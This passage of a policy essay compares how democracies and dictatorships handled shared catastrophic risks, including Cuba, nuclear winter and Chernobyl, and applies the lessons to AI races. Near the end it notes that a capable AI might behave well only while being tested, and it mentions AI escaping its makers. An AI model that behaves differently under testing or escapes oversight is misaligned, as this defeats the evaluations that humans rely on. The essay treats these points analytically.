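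Roosevelt made only a few large decisions about the bomb. *FDR and the bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016) lists the first committee on uranium in 1939, a wider research programme in late 1941, and the Army's entry into the project in mid-1942, around the time of the Berkeley meeting. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, when Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, warned him that the weapon might one day destroy modern civilisation, but Stimson meant its use by hostile states.

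So a few scientists and project managers decided a question that concerned the whole world. The United States was a democracy, but its voters could not punish anyone for a gamble they knew nothing about. Ord adds that secrecy prevented external review, and that the scientists had a motive to believe the reassuring answer because the bomb would greatly benefit their country. He suggests that a second team could have repeated the analysis, or a "red team" could have argued the case for stopping.

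### Hitler's reported reaction

Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, described a similar warning in a passage of his memoir *Inside the Third Reich* that Ord quotes. Speer says he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be sure of stopping a fission reaction once it had started, or whether it might keep spreading. Heisenberg gave no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth turning into "a glowing star" under his rule. At other times Hitler joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire, but he did not expect to live to see it.

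The interview on The Real News Network contrasts Hitler's reluctance with the American programme's willingness to run the risk. By this account, a personalist dictator was more careful about a shared danger than a democracy. That would count against any simple claim that dictators are the greater danger, but the evidence for the account is poor.

Speer is the only witness to what Hitler said. He published his memoir more than twenty years later, after presenting himself throughout that time as a decent technocrat who had known little of the regime's crimes, a portrayal historians have since shown to be false. He may also have misunderstood Heisenberg. In a lecture in February 1942, a few months before he briefed Speer, Heisenberg had assumed that a reactor would stabilise itself at a high energy level, which suggests he did not expect it to consume the planet.

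Even if Speer's account is accurate, Hitler gave up very little. Speer says that his reports from the physicists confirmed Hitler's view that there was not much profit in the matter. German scientists did not expect to produce a bomb in time to affect the war, so almost any ruler would have put the money into other weapons. The Americans faced a different choice because they thought they could build a bomb, and by the time they tested it they had a calculation showing that the test was safe.

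Hitler's supposed distaste for ruling a burning planet is consistent with the point that no ruler is insulated from extinction. But showing whether that distaste could restrain a personalist ruler would require a more reliable witness and a case in which the ruler had more to gain from taking the risk.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. After almost two weeks, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

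Both leaders knew about the danger this time. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, reported in *Kennedy* (1965) that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Nobody calculated those odds, and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later thought that the risk had been small, though still much too large for comfort. Kennedy's choice depended on the odds he believed at the time, which his recollection may overstate. If he believed they were even roughly that high, he accepted an enormous risk.

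Some of the danger came from events that neither leader controlled. Three of them happened on a single day, 27 October:

- Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, without permission from Moscow.
- Another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect it.
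- American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down.

Khrushchev had warned Kennedy the day before that they were both pulling on a rope with the knot of war tied in it, and that the knot might become too tight for either of them to undo. His letter and Kennedy's remark to Sorensen are good evidence that both men believed they shared the danger, and this belief restrained them. Kennedy did not retaliate when he learned about the lost plane, although his advisers had planned to attack the missile site responsible if that happened. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles even though doing so considerably damaged his prestige.

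But the danger did not prevent the crisis, and the American public pushed Kennedy towards it. His brother Robert recalled in *Thirteen Days* telling him that he would have been impeached if he had not acted. Kennedy took the risk even though Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told colleagues that the missiles hardly changed the military balance, a view the military chiefs disputed. Rendall and colleagues take the crisis as a sign that states might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI, especially if the rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. That fear seems reasonable if Kennedy would run such a risk over missiles of disputed value.

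### Brinkmanship

Kennedy's blockade created a chance that ships would clash at sea, one would sink, and the conflict would escalate, though the blockade itself did the Soviet Union little harm. The economist Thomas Schelling had described how this kind of risk puts pressure on an opponent two years earlier, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Schelling argued that a government cannot easily make a credible threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, because carrying it out would be suicidal and the other side knows it. But the government can take a step that raises the chance of a war nobody wants, which Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". He described brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war, "a risk that one does not completely control". He later pictured two climbers tied together near a cliff. Neither would believe the other's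 threat to jump, but one can frighten the other by dancing close to the edge, where he might slip.

This is the deliberate use of a shared accident risk, since the mere possibility of the disaster gives the threat its force.

The political scientist Robert Powell turned the idea into a formal model, most fully in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). Two states take turns choosing whether to back down or to hold on and accept a further chance of disaster. The contest ends when one backs down or the disaster happens. Each state's "resolve" is the highest risk it would run rather than give in.

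Suppose that prevailing is worth 10 to a leader, backing down is worth 0 and nuclear war is worth −90. Holding on at a 5% risk of war is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so the leader holds on. At a 10% risk it is worth 9 − 9 = 0, the same as backing down, so the leader's resolve is 10%. If backing down were worth −10, perhaps because voters would be furious, the leader's resolve would be 20%.

In Powell's model, the danger arises because neither state is sure of the other's resolve, so each holds on a little longer in the hope that the other will give way first. If both knew, the less resolute state would give way at once and there would be no danger. The more resolute state does not always win, because the other may take a larger risk in the hope of making it back down.

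In the first example, a leader who felt only a quarter of the damage from a war would have a resolve of about 31% instead of 10%. A state that backs down in a brinkmanship crisis removes the danger (q = 0 in the extended version of Tan's model), so the loss does not cancel out as it does in Tan's AI race, and insulation has its full effect.

### Whether wars are ever accidental

Brinkmanship blurs the contrast between a deliberate war and an accident, because leaders choose to risk a war without choosing to start one. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that it is misleading to call wars accidental. He thought that no wars are, and that "what is often unintended is the length and bloodiness of the war". A government may go to war because of bad information or wild optimism, but it still decides that fighting is better than the alternatives, and its opponent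 decides to fight back instead of submitting.

One reply is that Blainey makes his claim true partly by definition. If radar operators mistook a flock of geese for a missile attack and a president ordered retaliation, the order would be a decision, but most people would still call the war an accident. Another reply is that most of his evidence comes from a time when armies took days or weeks to mobilise and governments had time to reconsider. With nuclear weapons, governments have only minutes, and some officers are physically able to use the weapons themselves.

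In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for near-accidents of this kind. One happened during the Cuban missile crisis, when a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were on their way when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

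None of these incidents led to war, as Blainey's supporters can point out, and this may show that leaders and officers pull back when nobody wants to fight. But a few decades without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk was negligible, especially since avoiding war sometimes depended on one person's judgement.

The disagreement matters less for AI than it might seem. The statistics on war initiation include no accidental wars if Blainey is right and very few if he is wrong, so either way they give little or no direct evidence of how leaders treat the risk of an accident. Crises provide better evidence, because in them leaders of both a democracy and a party dictatorship knowingly accepted a danger they could not fully control.

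Those crises also resemble a loss of control over AI only in part, because once an AI system has escaped its makers, there may be nobody in a position to refuse. In the crises, a captain could decline to fire a torpedo, and an officer could block a runway.

### An AI race as a threat

A government might try to use the danger of an AI accident the way Kennedy used the danger of a clash at sea. It could announce that it would cut safety testing and build ever more powerful systems until its rival lifted trade restrictions or gave way over territory. This would work only if the rival believed that the danger was real, that it would grow while the dispute lasted, and that giving in would end it.

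All three conditions are harder to meet with AI. Khrushchev already believed that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but a leader who thinks of uncontrollable AI as science fiction will not give anything up to avoid it. They might even welcome the rival's haste, expecting it to produce only expensive failures.

The danger from AI also gives little sign of growing. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, both sides could watch ships approach the blockade line and forces go on alert, and they could slow down when the situation looked bad. A rival may never see the test results for an AI system, and the system might pass from safe to uncontrollable without anyone noticing, just as the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could not tell where the threshold was.

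Finally, a rival would have little reason to trust a promise to stop. Putting bombers on alert is useful only because it frightens the other side, so a government has good reason to stand them down once it gets what it wants. But building a powerful AI system brings wealth and military strength even if nobody fears it. The rival may therefore conclude that the threat is just an attempt to win the race, and speed up in response. A government that had already built the system could also promise to delete it and secretly keep a copy.

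A state that is far behind in the race might find the tactic more attractive, since it has less chance of winning and less to lose by disrupting the race. But its programme might not be advanced enough to frighten anyone. Deliberate use of shared danger seems unlikely to be a major cause of AI accidents, at least while governments disagree about whether the danger exists. Persuading them that it does would have the drawback of making such use a more plausible cause.

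Findings about leaders' behaviour in past crises should carry over almost unchanged to a military crisis over AI, where the same objections do not apply. A government that threatened to attack its rival's data centres, or moved forces towards Taiwan, where companies make much of the world's supply of advanced chips, would be practising a familiar kind of brinkmanship. The shared danger would be nuclear war, and both sides would believe it was real.

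### Nuclear winter

Kennedy and Khrushchev knew without a scientific model that nuclear war would be terrible. Nuclear winter was a forecast that scientists disputed from the start, so it resembles the AI danger more closely in that respect.

Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the forecast in *Science* in December 1983. They calculated that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun for weeks. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in continental interiors fell to between −15 and −25 °C in any season. Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds and oceans. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included both and found much milder cooling. Later models produced severe cooling again, and researchers still disagree about how much soot the fires would send into the upper atmosphere.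 Ord thinks there is a real possibility that such a winter would lead to human extinction.

The forecast of nuclear winter added a new risk to a first strike. In Tan's comparison, a state that destroys the enemy's whole arsenal escapes retaliation and wins. But if its attack burned enough cities to cause a nuclear winter, it would ruin itself even if the enemy never fired back. A country that wins an AI race but loses control of its system would be in a similar position.

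Ronald Reagan knew about the forecast. In a February 1985 interview with the *New York Times*, he compared nuclear winter with the effects of the volcanic eruption that had once caused a year without a summer. But he had already disliked nuclear weapons for a long time. He said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he announced his plan for a missile defence in March 1983, months before the forecast appeared. The interview shows that he took the warning seriously, but not that it changed his mind.

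In a March 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear war might affect the climate and presented this as another reason for its existing policies, which included new missiles and missile defence. A government can therefore accept a warning without changing what it does.

Mikhail Gorbachev gave the forecast more credit, saying in a 2000 interview that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Historians have no such direct statement from Hitler about his decisions. But Gorbachev was speaking fifteen years after he came to power, and he had other reasons to want arms control. The arms race heavily burdened the Soviet economy, and the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident affected him deeply.

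Both men therefore had reasons to reduce nuclear weapons even if the models were wrong. The contested forecast seems to have reinforced what they already wanted. A leader asked to slow an AI programme would have to give up a large prize because of the forecast alone, and the history of nuclear winter gives no indication of how often a leader would do that.

### What these cases can show about regime type

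The table sets out the leaders by type of government, along with two things that might explain their behaviour equally well.

| Leader and danger | Type of government | Did the leader believe in the danger? | What would caution have cost? | What the leader did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roosevelt and Truman, ignition | Democracy | Probably never heard of it | Perhaps a German lead | Continued the programme |
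| Hitler, ignition | Personalist | Unclear | Very little | Did not push for a bomb |
| Kennedy, Cuba | Democracy | Yes | Prestige, perhaps his office | Ran the risk, then compromised |
| Khrushchev, Cuba | Party dictatorship | Yes | Prestige and an ally's trust | Ran the risk, then withdrew |
| Reagan, nuclear winter | Democracy | Apparently | Little, if both sides disarmed | Built up arms, then negotiated cuts |
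| Gorbachev, nuclear winter | Party dictatorship | By his own account | Little, since cuts saved money | Negotiated cuts |

The cases in the table differ at least as much in how far leaders believed the warning, and in what they would give up by being cautious, as in type of government. The only personalist ruler is Hitler, who gave up almost nothing by being cautious and whose views were reported by an unreliable witness. With so few cases, no statistical method could separate the effect of regime type from the effects of the other two factors.

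By contrast, during the Cuban crisis Fidel Castro wrote Khrushchev a letter that Khrushchev read as a call for a nuclear first strike if the Americans invaded. Castro expected an invasion that would end his rule anyway, and a leader in that position has little to lose by risking nuclear war. His rule was more personal than Khrushchev's, which might suggest a dictator's recklessness, but insulation from the danger cannot explain the letter, because Cuba would have been among the first places destroyed.

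The sample also favors famous cases. People remember the Cuban crisis because it came close to disaster and then ended well. They are much less likely to have heard of warnings that leaders quietly accepted, or ignored without consequences. If the atmosphere had ignited, no historian would have survived to write about it, so the record can't include the worst outcomes.

In March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, said publicly that a new world war would mean the destruction of world civilisation. Khrushchev and other colleagues in the party leadership objected that this would weaken the country's resolve, and within weeks Malenkov retracted it. Powerful insiders of this kind, in Weeks's account, restrain a leader from starting wars. Here they punished a leader for admitting that a danger was shared, which complicates the idea that accountability makes leaders careful.

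A single case can still refute a universal claim. Kennedy's conduct shows that an elected leader may knowingly accept a high risk of shared ruin, and Khrushchev's shows that a dictator may make concessions to escape such a risk. The ignition scare shows that a democracy can make a decision about humanity's survival with no known involvement by its elected leader. These cases don't show which kind of regime does these things more often.

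## Whether warnings of accidents reach the leader

A leader who has never heard of a danger can take the risk without being bold. Roosevelt, for example, probably never heard of the ignition scare. Personalist rulers may be unaware of dangers more often than other leaders, because they choose their own advisers and can ruin them.

Dictators fear insiders because government insiders remove far more of them than popular uprisings do (Frantz and Ezrow, *The Politics of Dictatorship*, 2011). A ruler therefore promotes people who seem loyal or harmless over people who are good at the job. Their posts, and sometimes their lives, depend on the ruler's favour, so they have good reason to keep quiet when a project goes wrong, and so do their subordinates. If officials at each of four levels pass on bad news 70% of the time, only about a quarter of it reaches the top. The ruler then goes ahead with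 a project that a better-informed ruler with the same appetite for risk would have stopped.

The weak point in this argument is that rulers can guess why nobody brings them bad news. Suppose a ruler starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is unsafe. Candid engineers would find and report 90% of unsafe systems, so if they report no problem, the chance falls to about 1%. Frightened engineers would report only 20% of unsafe systems, so their silence should lower the chance only to about 8%. A ruler who mistakes frightened engineers for candid ones therefore underestimates the danger, and flatterers are unlikely to correct the mistake. A ruler who recognizes that the engineers are frightened avoids being falsely reassured but still cannot tell the safe systems from the unsafe ones.

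As with overconfidence, this mistake matters mainly when the rival might also hold back. If the rival is certain to go ahead, knowing the true risk would rarely change the ruler's decision.

### Why a ruler might want a poor adviser

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin first modelled the choice between loyal and competent advisers in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). One of them later called it a "toy model", one that gives a rough idea of how things work but no precise forecasts, in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013). *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) extends the idea to show how the advice a ruler receives can get worse over time.

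In each period of this model, the ruler is either safe or vulnerable to a challenger and does not know which. A cautious policy lowers the ruler's payoff but always keeps the ruler in power. A risky policy avoids that loss but brings down a vulnerable ruler. The ruler can hire an adviser who receives a signal about the danger. The ruler chooses how often that signal will be right, from half the time (no better than a guess) to always. The adviser may secretly sympathise with the opposition.

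Some invented numbers illustrate the problem with hiring the best adviser. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time. An honest adviser earns a wage of 1. An adviser who tells a vulnerable ruler that all is well gets 2 from the new government. If the ruler survives, the lie comes out and the adviser gets nothing.

An adviser who is always right knows that the lie will work, and the lie is worth 2, so a secret sympathiser tells it. An adviser who is right 70% of the time gets more false alarms than real ones, so a signal of danger means only a 37% chance that the ruler is vulnerable. Lying is then worth 0.74, which is less than the wage, so even a sympathiser stays honest.

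This honest but mediocre adviser misses 30% of real dangers, so the ruler falls in 6% of periods. If half of all candidates are secret sympathisers, the ruler falls in 10% of periods with a perfectly competent adviser. The mediocre adviser is the better choice as long as unnecessary caution does little harm.

Repression makes this worse because a ruler who has jailed or killed opponents is more likely to be killed by a successor. Such a ruler has more to fear from betrayal and so picks even less capable advisers. Bad advice should therefore be most common under rulers who have been repressive for a long time. Egorov and Sonin note that Francisco Franco had sharply reduced repression by the time he brought competent economists into Spain's government late in his rule, which is consistent with this pattern.

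The motive for betrayal disappears if the danger is an AI accident that would kill the adviser and the opposition too. Nobody gains by hiding it, and a ruler could safely appoint the best expert available. Advisers may still be incompetent, though, since people who are bad at judging reports of a plot are probably bad at judging other reports. Egorov and Sonin also argue that poor advisers can cause disasters even when the ruler's survival is not at stake and betrayal is not an option.

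One of their examples, Mao's Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, involved no enemy. Local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the campaign. At least this warning reached Mao, but he refused to believe it. He dismissed Peng and turned on others who shared Peng's doubts, which taught others to stay silent, and the famine went on.

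Way and Weeks argued that scientists are much less likely than generals to stage a coup, which gives a ruler less reason to fear competent scientists. The people running an AI programme might therefore be considerably more competent than those running the army.

### Mistakes in foreign policy

Frantz and Ezrow compare dictatorships run by a party, by the military as an institution, or by one person (personalist dictatorships). In the first two kinds, advisers have usually worked their way up a hierarchy, and the leader cannot replace them all at will. Personalist rulers tend to choose friends and relatives as advisers. Frantz and Ezrow therefore expected these rulers to misread their adversaries' threats more often. They compared how likely each kind of dictator was to misread signals and make errors during foreign-policy disputes, and they report that the results support their expectation.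 In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Putin’s War and Personalist Authoritarianism*, Frantz said that personalist rulers often make poor choices because they have purged anyone who might tell them the truth.

But when a ruler defies a credible threat, it is hard to tell whether the ruler misread it. The ruler may have understood it and not minded, because defeat would do an insulated leader little harm. Weeks's theory predicts the same behaviour without any failure of information. Defying a threat is also specific to conflict, because an adversary sends signals on purpose and wants the ruler to understand them, whereas a dangerous AI system does not threaten anybody in advance.

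The political scientist Tyler Jost, in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), pays less attention to who the advisers are than to the rules under which they work. Jost calculates that since the Second World War, states have failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the international crises they started. In many of those crises, officials somewhere in the government had information that should have given the leader pause. Jost's explanation rests on three main ways of organising the diplomats, soldiers and spies who advise a leader:

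- In an integrated system, officials can reach the leader and can also see and challenge each other's information. India moved to this arrangement in the late 1990s.
- In a siloed system, each agency reports upwards but cannot check the others, as in Pakistan in the 1990s.
- In a fragmented system, the leader keeps officials at a distance. For much of Khrushchev's rule, neither the foreign ministry nor the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, had a seat on the main decision-making bodies.

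To test the explanation, Jost recorded which system each of 152 countries had between 1946 and 2015. According to a review by the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, states with integrated systems achieved their goals in crises more often, and the type of system predicted performance better than the type of regime did.

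Some of the clearest examples involve elected leaders. Jawaharlal Nehru set up Indian outposts on disputed land in 1961. He believed that China was unlikely to retaliate, but his defence advisers feared that India could not hold the outposts. China attacked the following year. Before Lyndon Johnson escalated the Vietnam War in 1965, repeated wargames had forecast that bombing would not make North Vietnam abandon the southern insurgency. Johnson had moved decisions from the National Security Council to informal Tuesday lunches, partly because he feared dissent from officials.

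Johnson's fear is typical, because officials informed enough to prevent a blunder can also embarrass a leader or help remove one. Leaders choose an integrated system only when they do not see their officials as a political threat. Personalist rulers usually see them as a threat, and so do some presidents. Mastro thinks Donald Trump's treatment of the federal bureaucracy follows the same logic.

This evidence has problems too. A state that fails in a crisis may have taken a reasonable gamble and lost rather than miscalculated. Leaders also choose their own systems, and one who has already decided to fight may shut out officials who would object. Mastro adds that officials may know no more than the leader, and that leaders who receive accurate information still tend to fit it into what they already believe.

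One of the cases in Jost's *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* began with an accident, the collision of an American reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001. Jost uses this case, along with crises in 1962 and 1969, to argue that China is more prone to miscalculate when its agencies are fragmented or siloed. But the leaders' errors in 2001 were still about an adversary, namely what the Americans intended and how they would respond.

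### Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 is a better test, because the danger came from the country's own machine. The plant used RBMK reactors, a Soviet design in which graphite blocks sustain the reaction and water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some of the neutrons that drive the reaction. If it boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so the power rises and more water boils. The effect is strongest at low power.

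The control rods also had a flaw. Operators lowered them into the core to slow the reaction, but a length of graphite hung below the part of each rod that absorbed neutrons. When an operator lowered a fully withdrawn rod, the graphite pushed water aside at the bottom of the core, and the power there briefly rose. Pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore cause a surge.

Soviet specialists had learned about both problems before 1986. In November 1975, operators at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, were raising its power after a shutdown when part of the core overheated. A fuel channel ruptured and radioactive material escaped. Investigators recommended changes to the design. But the plant belonged to the secretive ministry that also made nuclear weapons, and that ministry did not properly share the findings with the operators of other plants, including Chernobyl, which belonged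 to the energy ministry.

In 1983, physicists starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl measured the power surge from the control rods. The designers wrote to the plants that they would fix the problem, but they had not done so by 1986, and the operating instructions did not explain the danger. INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes these events and concludes that people seem to have assumed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

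The conditions for the Chernobyl accident arose during a test of whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power fell much further than planned, and the operators pulled out most of the control rods to raise it. They knew they were breaking rules about how many rods had to stay in, but did not know that this could make the shutdown button dangerous. At 1.23 in the morning they pressed it, and within seconds explosions destroyed the reactor.

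Accurate information was also slow to reach the leadership after the accident. Some of the plant's instruments could not register high radiation, and its director, Viktor Bryukhanov, reported their low readings. Officials in Moscow at first heard that the reactor was intact. The authorities began to evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat only about 36 hours after the explosion.

Soviet leaders had received some warnings about the Chernobyl plant, though. In 1979 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, sent the party leadership a memo about shoddy construction there. KGB files released by Ukraine's security service in 2021 indicate that Moscow knew by 1983 that the plant was among the country's most dangerous, because it lacked safety equipment. Neither warning seems to have mentioned the control rods. At a Politburo meeting in July 1986, Gorbachev complained that for thirty years the scientists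 had told the leadership everything was safe.

A warning about the rods could have led to action. After the accident, Soviet engineers modified the rods and the fuel in the remaining RBMK reactors and made the emergency shutdown faster. Chernobyl therefore supports the claim that hidden information can cause a disaster without an enemy or a reckless leader.

Chernobyl is weaker evidence about personalist rule. Gorbachev led a party dictatorship whose senior officials could remove him, and his advisers were not incompetent favourites. Anatoly Aleksandrov, who headed the institute responsible for the reactor's physics, was a distinguished scientist and president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. But the reactor's creators also judged its safety, and admitting its flaws would have damaged them. Any government, personalist or not, could have the same problem with an AI programme.

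### Companies and democracies

Organisations in free countries suppress bad news too. Dmitry Chernov and Didier Sornette examined more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters, and *Mastering Uncertainty* (Sornette, 2025) summarises the results. In case after case, somebody had seen signs of danger and the organisation had suppressed them. Chernov and Sornette identified more than thirty recurring causes, including managers who do not want bad news, pressure for short-term profit, and regulators who serve the industry they are supposed to control.

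Their cases include Chernobyl, the explosion of the American space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against flying in the cold, because low temperatures might stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. The presidential commission that investigated found that the senior officials who approved the launch had never heard about the argument. The shuttle took off at 2 °C and broke up 73 seconds later.

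In 2008, engineers working for the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which owned the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami there could be nearly 16 metres high. The company gave the regulator that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami struck the plant.

Chernov and Sornette's review shows that concealment often precedes disasters, but not how much it raises the risk. To measure that, they would also need to study organisations that had no disaster, many of which probably hide bad news too. Hindsight can also make warnings look clearer than they were. Sornette writes that the Challenger engineers' data showed seal damage rising sharply in the cold, but the charts they used the night before the launch left out most of the flights without damage, which made the pattern much harder to see.

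Democracies are most secretive about weapons. In October 1957 a fire broke out in a reactor at Windscale in England that made plutonium for British bombs. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, read the inquiry's full report and kept it from the public, partly because he feared it would spoil his chances of nuclear cooperation with the United States. The full report came out thirty years later. Macmillan knew the findings and voters did not, so secrecy protected him from punishment. A secret military AI programme in a democracy could also protect a leader who knows about an accident.

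### Deaths from disasters

Comparing many countries avoids looking only at famous failures. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many natural disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths, and democracies had fewer deaths than dictatorships. Kahn estimated that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Because democracies are richer on average, a simple comparison of death tolls would overstate the effect of elections.

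Governments can prevent many earthquake deaths by enforcing building rules. In *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention* (2011), Philip Keefer, Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper found that corrupt governments, and dictatorships with weakly organised ruling parties, responded less than others did to a high risk of earthquakes. The contrast among dictatorships resembles Weeks's distinction between machines and personalist regimes.

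These results fit the idea that some rulers do not hear about dangers, but they fit other explanations at least as well. A dictator may know that builders are ignoring the rules and not care, because the victims cannot vote or stage a coup. The studies measure deaths but not what leaders knew, so they cannot show whether people died because leaders were uninformed, because leaders faced little threat of losing power, or because the state was too weak to enforce its rules.

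Dictatorships also hide deaths. When the Banqiao dam in China collapsed in 1975, the government kept the toll secret for years, and estimates still range from about 26,000 to well over 100,000. If dictatorships hide more deaths than democracies do, the true gap between their death tolls is wider than the recorded gap.

In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found evidence of this kind of concealment in a Chinese programme that began in 2004. The programme gave each province annual ceilings for accidental deaths, and exceeding a ceiling damaged officials' chances of promotion. Far more provinces reported totals just below their ceilings than just above them, which suggests that officials were adjusting the figures.

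Here the central government was trying to be careful, but by punishing officials for accidents it gave them a reason to hide them. A ruler who threatens to fire the head of an AI laboratory after any safety failure might similarly hear of fewer failures even though just as many occurred.

The programme still had some real effect. Deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. China's reported coal-mining deaths also dropped from almost 7,000 in 2002 to a few hundred a year by the late 2010s, while output more than doubled. Officials were probably hiding some deaths, but hiding thousands every year would be difficult.

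Cuba shows that a one-party state can be very good at safety when its leader takes an interest. Hurricane Flora killed more than a thousand Cubans in 1963, and Fidel Castro's government then built a civil defence system that moves whole districts out of a storm's path. The charity Oxfam America counted only 16 deaths in Cuba from six hurricanes between 1996 and 2002. Castro had seemed to urge a nuclear strike in 1962 but took care to protect Cubans from hurricanes, which is another sign that the same person can have different attitudes to war and to accidents.

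### A disaster that has never happened

Castro had seen what a hurricane could do. Keefer and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries. Earthquakes of a given size killed fewer people where earthquakes were common. Governments prepare for what they have experienced or expect soon, and no government has experienced a severe loss of control over AI.

Mines and reactors also have smaller accidents from which people can learn about larger ones. A coal ministry can count deaths every year, even if some of the numbers are false. The Leningrad accident involved the same reactor design as Chernobyl and some of the same physics. AI developers see plenty of minor failures, but each new system differs from the last, and a capable one might behave well only while engineers are testing it. People can reasonably disagree about whether a failure in a current system is evidence about future ones.

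The rarity of accidents also affects which advisers a leader trusts. Suppose an AI programme has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If an adviser correctly warns of this risk every year, there is still about an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. A leader who judges advisers by results will then come to regard that adviser as an alarmist and promote a colleague who said there was nothing to worry about. In wartime, by contrast, a general who promises an easy victory can lose all credibility within weeks.

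However, regime type matters less when engineers can detect few unsafe systems. In the earlier example, candid engineers could detect 90% of them, so hearing no warning lowered the estimated risk from 10% to about 1%, compared with 8% when the engineers were frightened. If engineers can detect only 20%, hearing no warning from candid ones lowers the estimate only to about 8%. If frightened engineers withhold the same proportion of their findings as before, the estimate is 9.6%. An open government has only a slight advantage in that case, but the advantage grows as safety tests improve.

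### Outside scientists

Scientists who do not work for the ruler have less to fear from reporting bad news. After Chernobyl, the first public alarm came from Sweden, where workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant detected radioactive dust on 28 April. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Outside scientists can also check one another's work, as agencies do in Jost's integrated system.

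They were much less successful at explaining why the reactor had exploded. In August 1986, Soviet officials presented their account to foreign experts in Vienna and put most of the blame on the operators. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) largely accepted this account in its first report on the accident because it depended on Soviet information. INSAG-7, published in 1992, shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design.

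Outside experts on AI would face a similar limit. Scientists could forecast nuclear winter from what they knew about smoke and sunlight, without knowing how warheads were designed. Similarly, AI researchers can study how people might lose control of AI in general, and run experiments on systems that developers have released. They can tell a ruler that such systems may be dangerous, but only people with access to the system in the ruler's own laboratory can say whether it is dangerous.

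Not every leader will listen to warnings. In the years before a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal in 1984, the local journalist Rajkumar Keswani published several articles warning about the plant. India had a free press and an elected government, but neither the company nor the authorities acted in time. In a dictatorship, such articles may never appear. Egorov and Sonin point out that a ruler who tolerates independent media gives up some power to whoever controls them. Rulers also suspect that warnings from a rival country are a trick to slow their programme down.

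Outsiders have done better when someone close to the leader vouched for them. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov advised Gorbachev and knew many American scientists. In 1986 he helped a private American group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, to show that outsiders could verify a ban on testing. A personalist ruler who has driven out independent-minded experts has fewer people who could vouch for outsiders.

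## What leaders and developers have said and done about AI risk

Warnings about AI have certainly reached President Donald Trump. The heads of leading AI companies have issued them publicly, so frightened officials could not have kept them from him. His view of them is harder to establish, because he has said different things within days and his government has not always acted in line with his statements.

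### Trump's words and his government's decisions

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged companies to improve their AI models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The next day Trump rejected a slowdown but allowed for guardrails, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*.

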